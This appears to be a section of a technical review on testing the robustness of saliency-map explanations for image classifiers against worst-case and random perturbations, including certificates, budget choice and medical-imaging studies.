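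One way to check a search is to run it longer and see whether the result gets worse. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did this for a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients and can therefore also test LIME. The algorithm keeps a population of perturbed pictures, favours those that change the map most while keeping the class, and recombines and randomly alters them over many rounds. For the one face photograph shown, the result levelled off after about 300 rounds, and populations above 500 made little difference. The paper used 500 rounds with a population of 1,000.

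### Half a million random images against a search

Huang and colleagues then gave the genetic algorithm and random sampling 500,000 images each and compared the largest map changes each method found. The figures below are max-sensitivity, averaged over 100 pictures per dataset. The maps here can differ by far more than 2, unlike those of Yeh and colleagues. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs.

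| Dataset and radius | Random sampling | Search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA, 0.05 | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

The random test used ten thousand times as many images as the 50 of Yeh and colleagues and still missed most of the worst-case change on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The search was aiming at a slightly different target, the mean squared difference between maps, so a search for max-sensitivity itself might have widened the gap. The ratio is higher for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per picture, than for MNIST, with 784. The factor √(d/k) would lead one to expect this, but the models and radii differ as well. (Huang and colleagues say that the local Lipschitz estimate also came from random sampling. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in fact used Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison applies directly only to the method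 of Yeh and colleagues.)

They also estimated how often a random image within the radius would fail, meaning that the class stayed the same but the correlation between the two maps fell below 0.4. Plain sampling cannot measure very rare failures, so they used subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the images pass an easy threshold, a tenth of those pass a harder one, and so on for five stages, the probability of passing all five is one in 100,000. For one set of CelebA pictures, subset simulation needed 35,000 samples, while plain sampling would have needed about 10¹⁵ for the same accuracy.

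| Model | Worst correlation found by search | Typical probability of a random failure |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.06 | 2 in 100 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.02 | 8 in a billion |
| CelebA, ordinary | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.25 | At most 4 in 10⁴⁴, the limit of the method |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 0.55 | At most 4 in 10⁴⁴ |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the search found heatmaps with almost no resemblance to the originals, although a million random images drawn around a typical picture would probably include no failures. For the adversarially trained version, the probability of failure under random sampling was too small for the method to measure, but the average worst correlation was still well below the threshold of 0.4. The adversarially trained CelebA model was the only one whose average stayed above the threshold.

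These probabilities need some caution because Huang and colleagues averaged their logarithms, which gives little weight to a few pictures that fail often. In a separate comparison averaged over ten CIFAR-10 seeds (their word for test pictures), the corresponding probability was about 45 per cent instead of 8 in a billion. The probability evidently varies enormously between pictures, so a tester should report its spread as well as an average.

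### How a proof works

A certificate can rule out a successful attack within its radius, which a failed search cannot do, but the available certificates cover only small radii. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes an earlier approach based on the regions where a ReLU network is linear. It calculates how far an image can change in any direction and stay in its region, and within that distance the gradient map is constant. This approach depends on the network's structure, and the paper instead uses randomized smoothing, which works for any classifier.

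*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies this technique to individual pixels. The tester makes many copies of the picture, adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, and computes a heatmap for each. In each heatmap, the tester labels the highest-scoring pixels, for instance the top 20 per cent, "important" and the rest "unimportant". The method certifies a pixel's label if the pixel receives it with a probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains.

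The guarantee follows from the overlap between two clouds of noise. If δ is short compared with σ, the noisy copies of x + δ are mostly pictures that could also have come from x, so the labels cannot differ much in frequency. In the worst case, a probability of τ falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label remains the more common one as long as this exceeds one half, which holds for every perturbation with an L2 length below

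R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. The L∞ budget this covers is R divided by √n. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, √n is 388, so the budget is only 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. In an 8-bit file, R allows about 22,000 of the 150,528 values to change by one grey level each.

Even raising τ to 0.9999 increases the radius only to 0.93. To cover the usual 8/255 with τ = 0.99, σ would have to be 5.2. The typical noise would then be about five times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise the picture. The certificate is therefore better suited to small L2 budgets, or to changes in a small part of the picture, than to the usual L∞ budgets.

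The tester must also show that the probability exceeds τ, which takes many copies. Even if a pixel has the same label in every copy, it takes 688 copies to be 99.9 per cent confident that its probability is above 0.99. A simple correction that extends this confidence to all 50,176 pixels at once raises the number to 1,765.

### What the certificates have achieved

Levine and colleagues certify the whole map through its top-K overlap. Suppose K is 1,000 and the 600th-ranked pixel scores so far above the 1,400th that no permitted perturbation can reverse their order. Then at least 600 of the top 1,000 pixels must stay in the top 1,000. If more than 400 left, at least 401 pixels from outside the top 1,000 would replace them, and at least one of these would have ranked below 1,400th. That pixel cannot overtake any of the first 600, so all 600 would still be in the top 1,000, which contradicts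 the assumption that more than 400 left.

When they applied this to a version of SmoothGrad with scores scaled from 0 to 1, the certificate was vacuous. SmoothGrad usually averages about 50 noisy maps, and with so few samples, sampling uncertainty alone requires a gap of at least 0.79 between the two pixels' scores. With 8,192 samples the required gap falls to about 0.06, but the certificate was still too weak to be useful. Their alternative, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives a score of 1 to the highest-scoring fraction of pixels in each noisy map and 0 to the rest before averaging. This widens the gaps and produces useful bounds on ImageNet.

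Those bounds apply to an L2 radius of 0.03. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the whole picture, changes each value by a fiftieth of a grey level, far less than an 8-bit file can record. An 8-bit picture within this radius can differ from the original by one grey level in at most 58 of its 150,528 values. The result was an advance in method because it gave a proof for pictures of ordinary size, but the radius is too small to cover the noise of a real camera.

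*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It compared the share of pixels with a certified label, how well the certified pixels located the right object, and how much removing them lowered the model's confidence. LRP and RISE gave the best balance of the three. RISE covers random parts of the picture and averages the masks, weighted by the model's response.

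The second and third measures are necessary because a constant heatmap would have 100 per cent of its pixels certified. The certified share can also be misleading for a real explanation. If only the top 5 per cent of pixels count as important, a method could reach 90 per cent by certifying unimportant background pixels and abstaining on the whole object. Reporting the share separately for important and unimportant pixels would reveal this.

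### The certificate covers a different explanation

In both papers, the proof applies only to the smoothed map, which averages or takes a vote over hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of the image. A certificate for smoothed Grad-CAM therefore gives no guarantee to a radiologist whose software shows a plain Grad-CAM map. With σ = 0.25, the typical noise is 64 grey levels, so the certified map describes how the model responds to very noisy copies of the scan as well as to the scan itself.

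Sarpong and Commey describe the resulting tension as one between faithfulness at a single picture and faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood. The smoothed map can be the better description. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient at the point (20, 11.9) gives b no importance, although raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. At (20, 12.1) the gradient gives all the importance to b. A heavily smoothed gradient assigns about half the importance to each input at both points, which is more stable and also closer to the function's behaviour over larger changes.

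The certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including any that change the predicted class. A tester who also wants to guarantee that the prediction stays the same can certify the classifier separately and report the smaller of the two radii.

### Whether typical or worst cases matter

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues for testing typical cases. Its Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) measures the average drift of an explanation under small changes that could occur in normal use, and excludes worst-case perturbations by design. The results of Huang and colleagues offer some support. Ordinary sensor noise is not chosen to expose weaknesses, and a user will hardly ever meet a failure that has a probability of 8 in a billion. An average also doesn't depend on how strong a search the tester runs, so two testers with the same noise and enough samples will get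 the same answer.

An average can hide important failures, though. Suppose a heatmap drifts by 0.1 in 99 of 100 cases and by 2 in the other, which makes that explanation useless. The mean drift is 0.119, so the ERI is 0.89, only slightly below the 0.91 it would be if every case drifted by 0.1. The paper's own stability axiom limits drift for every perturbation up to size ε, and an average cannot check whether that limit always holds.

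Worst-case tests are useful partly for security. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that somebody could alter a picture slightly to draw attention away from the relevant features, and that this would be hard to detect because the label stays the same. Worst-case tests are also useful when there is no attacker, because real disturbances such as compression, blur or slight movement change many pixels in a coordinated way, unlike uniform noise, and may fall in one of the few directions to which the heatmap responds strongly. We can infer little about such changes from a failure rate under uniform noise, whereas a proof covers any that fit within its radius.

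As in the one-layer example, a worst-case failure may come from the model. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results this way, so those results may be a reason to distrust or retrain the network rather than replace the explanation method.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring both the worst case and the probability of failure. In their tests on MNIST, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did best on both measures, and Guided Backpropagation and gradient × input did poorly. A tester who only wants to rank methods may therefore get by with the test that needs less computation. For a claim about safety in use, the choice of test depends on who can alter the pictures. If nobody can, the failure rate under the scanner's noise is the more relevant figure. At 10,000 scans a day, a rate of 2 in 100 means 200 misleading heatmaps a day, while 8 in a billion means one in about 34 years. If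 somebody can tamper with the pictures and would gain from a misleading heatmap, that rate offers no protection, and the tester needs a strong worst-case search or a certificate.

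## How a small budget can hide fragility

Suppose a search finds a change of 2/255 that moves a heatmap from a lesion to healthy tissue without changing the predicted class. Budgets of 3/255 and 8/255 also permit that change, because every norm ball contains all the smaller ones around the same picture. An explanation that fails at a small budget therefore fails at every larger one. But an explanation that passes at 2/255 may still fail at 3/255, because the test didn't cover pictures that differ from the original by 3/255, and any of them could have an unrelated heatmap.

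Let M(ε) be the largest difference between the original heatmap and the heatmap of any permitted picture within budget ε. M(ε) never decreases as ε grows, so if a search finds a difference of 0.6 at 2/255, M is at least 0.6 at all larger budgets. A search that finds no difference gives only the trivial bound M ≥ 0. A pass at a large budget would also cover smaller budgets, but a failure is harder to interpret because a large change can alter the evidence in the picture.

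This rule does not strictly apply to averages over random noise. In an image with many pixels, noise with σ = 0.02 almost never produces an image that noise with σ = 0.01 would produce, so the tester has to measure each noise level separately.

### A jump just outside the budget

A model with two inputs can show how passing a stability test can mislead. Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), with input (0.52, 0.50). The output is 0.52, and the plain gradient gives all the importance to x₁. To change this, a tester has to make x₂ larger than x₁. An L∞ budget of ε lets the tester lower x₁ and raise x₂ by ε each, so the gap of 0.02 closes when ε reaches 0.01.

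At 2/255, or 0.0078, the most damaging change gives (0.5122, 0.5078). The larger input is still x₁, so the heatmap is identical and the explanation passes with a perfect score. Even an exhaustive search would find no failure, because none exists within this budget. If the budget increases by one grey level to 3/255, or 0.0118, the inputs can become (0.5082, 0.5118). All the importance then moves to x₂, although the output falls by only 0.008.

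Both gradient maps correctly give the slope at their own point. Raising x₂ by 0.03 would raise the output to 0.53, but a user could conclude from the original map that x₂ doesn't matter, and trust that conclusion because the map passed a stability test.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem here. With (0, 0) as the reference, x₁ is the larger input along the whole path, so it receives all the importance until the two inputs swap order. By contrast, if SmoothGrad adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each input and averages over many copies, the importance of x₁ is the share of copies in which x₁ is larger.

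| Budget | Importance of x₁, plain gradient | Importance of x₁, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 51% |
| 3/255 | 0% | 49% |

At 2/255, the plain gradient's map does not move, while SmoothGrad's shifts slightly. A tester who stops there would rank the plain gradient as more stable, but the order reverses at 3/255.

### From two inputs to a ReLU network

The example resembles real classifiers because a ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the max-pooling layers in many image classifiers compute it directly. In a ReLU network, the plain gradient map stays constant until a ReLU unit switches between zero and a positive value.

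For a unit in the first layer that receives w·x + b, the smallest L∞ budget that can switch it is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, w is (1, −1) and b is 0, so the formula gives 0.02/2 = 0.01, as before.

A large classifier has millions of ReLU units, and some are nearly always close to switching. Even a tiny perturbation therefore switches many units, but most of these switches change the gradient map only slightly. The classifier's stability curve should therefore change in many small steps rather than one large one. The example exaggerates how sudden the change is, but a larger step can still occur where an influential unit switches or many units switch together, and measurements taken before that step do not show its size.

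A limit on the model's curvature would let a tester draw conclusions about larger budgets. For the one-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* proves that the gradient map changes by at most

K · ‖w‖² · ‖δ‖₂,

where K is the largest absolute value of H″, the curvature of H. The limit grows in proportion to the perturbation, so the map cannot suddenly jump. For softplus, K is β/4. As β increases and softplus approaches ReLU, K grows without bound and the guarantee disappears. The paper's limit for Integrated Gradients also contains K and fails in the same way. Networks with smooth activations have a finite K, but if it is large, their heatmaps can change almost as abruptly.

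### Stability curves that cross

In this invented example, Method A's heatmap hardly changes under perturbations of up to 2 grey levels and then breaks down, while Method B's becomes slightly less similar to the original with each increase.

| Budget in grey levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, similarity | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Method B, similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

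Researchers who test only at 2/255 would recommend Method A, and those who test only at 4/255 would recommend Method B, even though both groups would have measured correctly. With linear interpolation between the points, the curves cross at about 2.7 grey levels.

Testers often want a single number that does not depend on one chosen budget. One candidate is the smallest failing budget, which is the smallest budget at which a search finds a perturbation that pushes the similarity for a given picture below the threshold. If we treat the two curves as results for one picture and use a threshold of 0.7, Method A first fails between 2 and 4 grey levels, and Method B between 4 and 8. With a threshold of 0.88, Method A still first fails between 2 and 4, but Method B first fails between 1 and 2. The smallest failing budget therefore removes the dependence on ε but depends more on the threshold. It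 also doesn't measure how bad the failure is, so a map that drops just below the threshold counts the same as one that becomes unrelated to the original.

The smallest budget at which a search finds a failure is only an upper limit, because a stronger search might find a failure at a smaller budget. If some images don't fail at any tested budget, the tester can't calculate an average but can report the share of images that have failed by each budget. The tester doesn't need to search at every budget. If an image fails at 16 grey levels, the tester can try 8, then 4 or 12, and so on, and find the smallest failing budget to the nearest whole level in four more searches. This shortcut relies on each search finding a failure if one exists.

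Another candidate is the average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by the width of the tested range.

| Range of budgets | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 grey levels | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0 to 4 grey levels | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0 to 8 grey levels | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The area uses every measurement and needs no threshold, but which method scores better depends on where the range ends. Over the range up to 4, the two methods tie even though Method A has already broken down. The area can be the same for a map that degrades gradually and one that stays perfect and then collapses.

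Averaging over images can also hide sudden changes. Suppose ten heatmaps each go from unchanged to unrelated in one step, the first at 1 grey level, the next at 2, and so on up to 10. The average similarity then falls smoothly, by about a tenth of the total drop per grey level, even though each heatmap changes abruptly. A tester could reveal the jumps by reporting the smallest budget at which each heatmap fails, along with the similarity just before and after the change.

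### Ten explanation methods at 2/255

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested medical classifiers mainly with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, all at 224 × 224 pixels. Four of their eight models were convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt). The other four were vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT), which divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another. The models were 91 to 95 per cent accurate on the unchanged pictures.

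On the convolutional networks, Repetto and colleagues tested the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that suppresses features shared with similar classes. On the transformers, they tested AttnLRP, which extends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to attention layers, and LibraGrad, which adjusts how gradients flow back through the network. They kept only the positive scores in each heatmap.

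They identify the pixels that score highest in the original heatmap, then search for a perturbation that lowers the average score of those pixels. A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 discourages changes in the prediction. The search takes 100 steps from the original picture, cuts the perturbation back to the budget after each step, and keeps the most damaging picture that the model still assigns to the original class. They ran it on 100 random pictures for each explanation method. They also applied three natural disturbances to all the test pictures, namely reduced contrast, JPEG compression and grainy speckle noise.

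The table gives the SSIM between the original and the new heatmap for ResNet50 on skin photographs.

| Method | Search at 2/255 | Reduced contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| FinerCAM | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
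| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A budget of 2/255 was large enough to reveal serious instability in most of these methods. Grad-CAM++ looked almost perfectly stable under reduced contrast, with an SSIM of 0.95, but changing each pixel value by at most two grey levels in a pattern chosen by the search lowered its SSIM to 0.53. These failures also apply at every larger budget, which would allow the same changes. They may understate the problem, since the search tried to lower the scores of the top pixels rather than the SSIM.

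The JPEG and speckle columns are harder to interpret. The classifier's accuracy was 90 per cent under reduced contrast but only 77 per cent under JPEG compression and 73 per cent under speckle noise, so some of the heatmaps in those columns explain a different prediction from the original.

On the transformers, AttnLRP was more stable under attack than LibraGrad. For ViT, AttnLRP's SSIM was 0.95 on skin photographs, 0.92 on chest X-rays and almost 1 on retinal scans, while LibraGrad's was 0.59, 0.27 and 0.59. A small budget can produce a near-perfect score like the one on retinal scans even if a slightly larger budget would substantially change the explanation, so the sweep over other budgets matters most for that result.

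In that sweep, Repetto and colleagues ran the search at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 grey levels. The heatmaps differed more from the originals as the budget grew, on all three datasets and by all three measures. On the retinal scans, AttnLRP's SSIM stayed at roughly 0.9 or above for the three transformers they plotted. On the chest X-rays, the plotted values fell as low as about 0.4. So the near-perfect result for retinal scans at 2/255 holds up fairly well at larger budgets, which the test at 2/255 could not have shown.

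The sweep covers only SmoothGrad and AttnLRP, the methods that had done best at 2/255, so the results don't show whether the curves of the other eight methods would cross. A method that did poorly at 2/255 but then levelled off could overtake SmoothGrad at 8/255, but the selection would have excluded it from the sweep.

Small differences between methods at 2/255 also deserve caution, because each method was tested on its own random set of 100 pictures. On ConvNeXt, DeepLIFT and gradient × input have identical scores for every natural disturbance and dataset, which suggests that the software computed the same heatmap for both. Under attack on skin photographs, however, they scored 0.44 and 0.39. If the heatmaps were the same, the choice of pictures probably explains the 0.05 gap. The difference between Grad-CAM and FinerCAM in the table is only slightly larger, at 0.06.

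### The same score for every disturbance

SmoothGrad's SSIM is 0.61 or 0.62 in every column of the table, which is odd because the search and the three natural disturbances clearly differ in strength. The study's two other measures also barely vary. The L2 distance between heatmaps lies between 9.49 and 9.60, and the agreement score, which compares how the importance is spread over the picture, lies between 0.75 and 0.78. By contrast, Grad-CAM++'s SSIM ranges from 0.53 to 0.95 over the same four tests.

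One possible reason is that SmoothGrad's maps vary between runs. If two maps of the same unchanged picture already had an SSIM of about 0.62, mild disturbances would leave the score there, and all four columns would measure SmoothGrad's randomness. This is an inference, because Repetto and colleagues report no second run on unchanged pictures and do not give SmoothGrad's noise level or number of samples. If they used the same random noise for both maps, variation between runs cannot be the reason.

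The other results partly support this explanation. ResNet50 on chest X-rays scored between 0.61 and 0.64 in all four tests, and ConvNeXt on skin photographs scored between 0.81 and 0.82. These scores would fit re-run variation that differs by network and dataset. ConvNeXt on retinal scans fits less well, scoring 0.80 under reduced contrast and 0.92 under JPEG compression. SmoothGrad's heatmaps also moved further from the originals as the attack budget grew. Randomness alone therefore can't explain all the results.

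Results from other random methods can vary a lot between runs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* compared masks made with five random seeds for the same picture and model. The overlap between two masks was only 52 to 62 per cent of the total area they covered.

A second run on each unchanged picture would show how much of the dissimilarity the attack caused. Suppose unrelated pictures have an average SSIM of 0.30. If two runs on the same picture agree at 0.63, the formula for R(ε) gives (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.63 − 0.30) = 0.97, so the attack did almost no damage. If they agree perfectly, R is 0.46, so the attack removed more than half of the similarity above the 0.30 average. The published 0.62 is compatible with either result. A stability curve that starts at 1/255 can't be used to tell them apart because it has no point at ε = 0.

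Repetto and colleagues mainly recommend SmoothGrad, which they conclude is the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. If most of its apparent instability comes from variation between repeated runs, its maps are even more stable under small perturbations than the table suggests.

### Instability without any search

A small budget can sometimes reveal fragility, even when the perturbation is random noise. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) wanted to use heatmaps to separate skin lesions from their background, and first checked whether the heatmaps were stable. Their classifier was an EfficientNet-B4 trained to distinguish melanoma from other lesions in 380 × 380 pixel images. They made three noisy copies of each image by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, then averaged the SSIM between the original image's Grad-CAM map and the maps for the three copies.

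Of 3,000 training pictures, 744 (24.8 per cent) had an average SSIM below 0.7. The mean over all pictures was 0.758, and individual averages ranged from 0.451 to 0.967. The noise is faint. It changes a typical pixel value by about 2.6 grey levels if it was added on a 0–1 pixel scale, or by about 0.6 if it was added after normalisation. The paper doesn't specify which. Grad-CAM is deterministic, so variation between runs should not explain the result.

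However, the share of failures depends heavily on the threshold. The median SSIM was 0.766, so raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.766 would double the share of unstable pictures to a half. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.7. The published procedure also does not require the predicted class to stay the same, so some of the changed maps may belong to pictures whose predicted class changed. Such changes are probably rare with noise this faint, but the model was only 85 per cent accurate on test images, and borderline pictures may have been common.

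Attia and Mukherjee read an unstable map as a sign that the model is following something other than the lesion, but their result does not establish this, because a heatmap could also move between two parts of the same lesion. A heatmap could also stay fixed on the wrong object, and a screen for stability might well let it through. In their own pictures, a related method, Grad-CAM++, consistently highlighted the measuring ruler in the corner of the photographs. Their treatment of the unstable pictures is still sensible. They kept these pictures and trained the model on two versions with altered backgrounds instead of one, so they lost no data when a picture was flagged by mistake.

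The results of this study and the attack at 2/255 are informative despite the small budgets because both found failures. If all 3,000 maps had passed, Attia and Mukherjee could have concluded much less from only three noisy copies of each picture.

### Training budget and test budget

Adversarial training raises a related problem. Developers who train a classifier to resist attacks up to 8/255 may test its explanations at the same budget, so the test covers only the changes the model was trained to resist.

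Changing the two-input example slightly shows what such a test could miss. Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂ − 0.05), again at (0.52, 0.50). The gap between the two terms is now 0.07, so an L∞ change has to exceed 0.035, or 8.9 grey levels, before the importance moves to x₂. The explanation is stable at a budget of 8/255, but a change of 9/255 can reverse it. If training pushed the jump just beyond the training budget, the model would get a perfect result in a test that used the same budget.

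Whether adversarial training does this is an open question. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how it affects gradient maps. For a small L∞ budget ε, the largest change in a logit is approximately ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. A model that resists such changes therefore needs a gradient with a small L1 norm, which tends to produce maps with few high scores. The paper proves a version of this for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit where the training budget shrinks to zero and the amount of data and number of neurons grow.

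The experiments used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, with models trained at several budgets. Larger training budgets gave sparser gradient maps. All the models were tested with the same attack on their predictions, at 8/255, which makes their accuracy comparable. If each model had been tested at its own training budget, a model trained at 2/255 would have had a much easier test than one trained at 8/255.

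Lunk and colleagues did not measure whether the maps stayed the same when the picture changed, and their theory does not imply that the maps would. A small gradient means the logit changes slowly, but the gradient map is stable only if the gradient itself changes slowly, which requires low curvature. In the altered max example, the gradient has the same L1 norm on both sides of the jump, yet the two maps have nothing in common.

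*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured stability by comparing heatmaps under a range of Gaussian noise levels that left the prediction unchanged. Its adversarial training budget was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and 1/255 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarially trained models had more similar maps than ordinary ones on all three datasets. Testing several noise levels is better than testing at a single budget matched to training, but average results under random noise cannot rule out a jump in the heatmap along one particular direction just outside the training budget.

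The paper's other stability measure, relative output stability (ROS), gave the opposite result. Lower ROS is better, but adversarial training raised it from 11.03 to 13.12 for gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. The paper interprets this as a trade-off in which maps become more stable against changes in the input but less stable relative to changes in the output. Blurring the network's internal activations with a filter lowered the Fashion-MNIST figure to 11.77.

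Part of the trade-off may come from the measures. Adversarial training is meant to make the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator of ROS, so the ratio can get worse even when the map changes less. Sparsity may also explain some of the improvement in similarity under noise, because the paper measures similarity with SSIM, which favours sparse maps, and adversarial training makes maps sparser. On Fashion-MNIST, a sparsity index rose from 0.54 to 0.74, where 0 means all pixels have equal scores and 1 means only a single pixel is marked. Measuring SSIM between maps of unrelated pictures, separately for each model, would show how much of the increase comes from sparsity.

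The paper does not state the radius of the L∞ ball in which it computed ROS, so readers can't tell whether that radius was smaller than, equal to or larger than the training budget. This matters a great deal for the models trained at only 1/255. To look for a jump at the edge of the training budget, a tester could run the same worst-case search on models trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, using radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 for each. If similarity dropped sharply just past each model's training budget, the stability would be tied to that budget. If similarity declined at about the same radii for all three models, training would have had little to do with where the explanations fail.

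## When a budget is too large

The perturbation budget ε needs an upper limit because a large enough budget lets the tester replace the picture with a different one, which would change any useful heatmap. Small budgets can hide fragility, but raising ε until the explanation breaks doesn't show that the explanation is fragile.

1. An explanation should stay the same only if the evidence in the image stays the same.
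2. Large perturbations alter the evidence.
3. Some instability at large ε is therefore correct behaviour, and a test that counts it as failure penalises good explanations.

Some large perturbations alter the evidence in an image, but not all do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19 to replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. Random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch in place, and they call that noise imperceptible. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), an optimised perturbation can alter evidence by masking features of the original class or by adding features of another. When the researchers subtracted such features from a photograph of a tree frog, a classifier's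 prediction changed from tree frog (87.5 per cent confidence) to African chameleon (81 per cent).

A heatmap may change when the evidence in the image changes, but it does not always have to. If a lesion fades to half its contrast, the evidence is weaker, but a heatmap that shows where the evidence lies should still mark the lesion.

A budget that is too large does not by itself justify dismissing a particular failure. A search at 16/255 may still return a perturbation that leaves the evidence in the image intact, so the tester has to look at the perturbed image first.

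### What a person sees and what the model uses

"Evidence" can mean the features a person would point to or the features that drive the model's output. Mouton and colleagues show how much these can differ. For each medical training image, they picked a class at random and changed the pixels by at most 4/255 until a classifier predicted that class. They relabelled each image with its new class and trained a second classifier on these images alone. The visible anatomy no longer matched the labels, so the second classifier could learn only from the patterns that the small changes had added. On unaltered test images, the second classifier still reached a balanced accuracy of 81.6 per cent for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50, and 59.2 per cent for tissue slides, where guessing gives 11.

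Those patterns are real evidence to the model, and a perturbation of 4/255 is enough to replace them. If evidence means what the model uses, a heatmap may be correct to change at a budget that testers regard as small, and no fixed ε is safe. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) accepts this reading. Most of the methods it tested drew nearly the same map for a picture and for a copy altered to mislead the classifier. The paper argues that the map should reflect the different decision, although one could count it as an advantage that the map still finds the object. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) similarly expects a good map to mark a feature that the model relies on, however hard the feature is to see.

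Basing the limit on what the model uses fits the purpose of an explanation, which is to describe the model. But it is hard to do in practice, because the tester would need a trustworthy account of what the model uses, which is what the heatmap is meant to provide. Comparing internal activations gives only a partial check. Testers don't need an explanation method to check what a person sees, so that is the more practical basis for an upper limit. If a heatmap moves while the visible evidence is intact, the user has a problem whether the cause is the explanation method or the model.

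### Three limits

Papers often justify a budget by saying that the changes are too small to matter. "Too small to matter" can mean that nobody can see the changes, that the correct label stays the same, or that the image still resembles the data the model was built for. Each of the invented examples below fails one of these conditions but meets the other two.

| Limit | A case that crosses only this limit |
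|---|---|
| A viewer can see the change | Somebody brightens a photograph of a dog by 20 grey levels. It looks lighter, but it is still an ordinary photograph of a dog. |
| The correct label changes | A classifier sorts lung nodules by whether they are wider than 6 mm. Widening one from 5.9 to 6.1 mm changes its edge by an eighth of a pixel at 1.6 mm per pixel, or about 2 grey levels if the nodule is 16 levels brighter than the tissue around it. |
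| The image no longer resembles the model's data | A checkerboard pattern raises and lowers alternate pixels by one grey level. Viewers don't notice it and the label stays the same, but no camera produces it. |

None of these limits marks the exact point where the evidence changes. The visibility limit can be too strict, since a visibly brighter photograph of a dog still contains the same dog. The label limit is too generous, because some of the evidence for a class can disappear while the class stays correct. Visibility is the safer of the two for testing explanations. If a trained viewer can't detect a change, the evidence that viewer relies on hasn't changed, except where the label depends on a measurement finer than the eye can make.

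### Digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter an image's true label while the model's prediction stays the same. They took a handwritten digit from MNIST and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that image within the budget. For the L0 version, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

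Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| Change | Share of digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels in successful cases | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
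| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The percentages are lower limits on the share of digits that have an image of a different digit within the budget, because a better search might find more. At 0.4, editing by hand more than doubled the automatic result. The paper's counts for the L0 attack are slightly off, since 55 changed, 34 unchanged and 18 undecided digits add up to 107 rather than 100.

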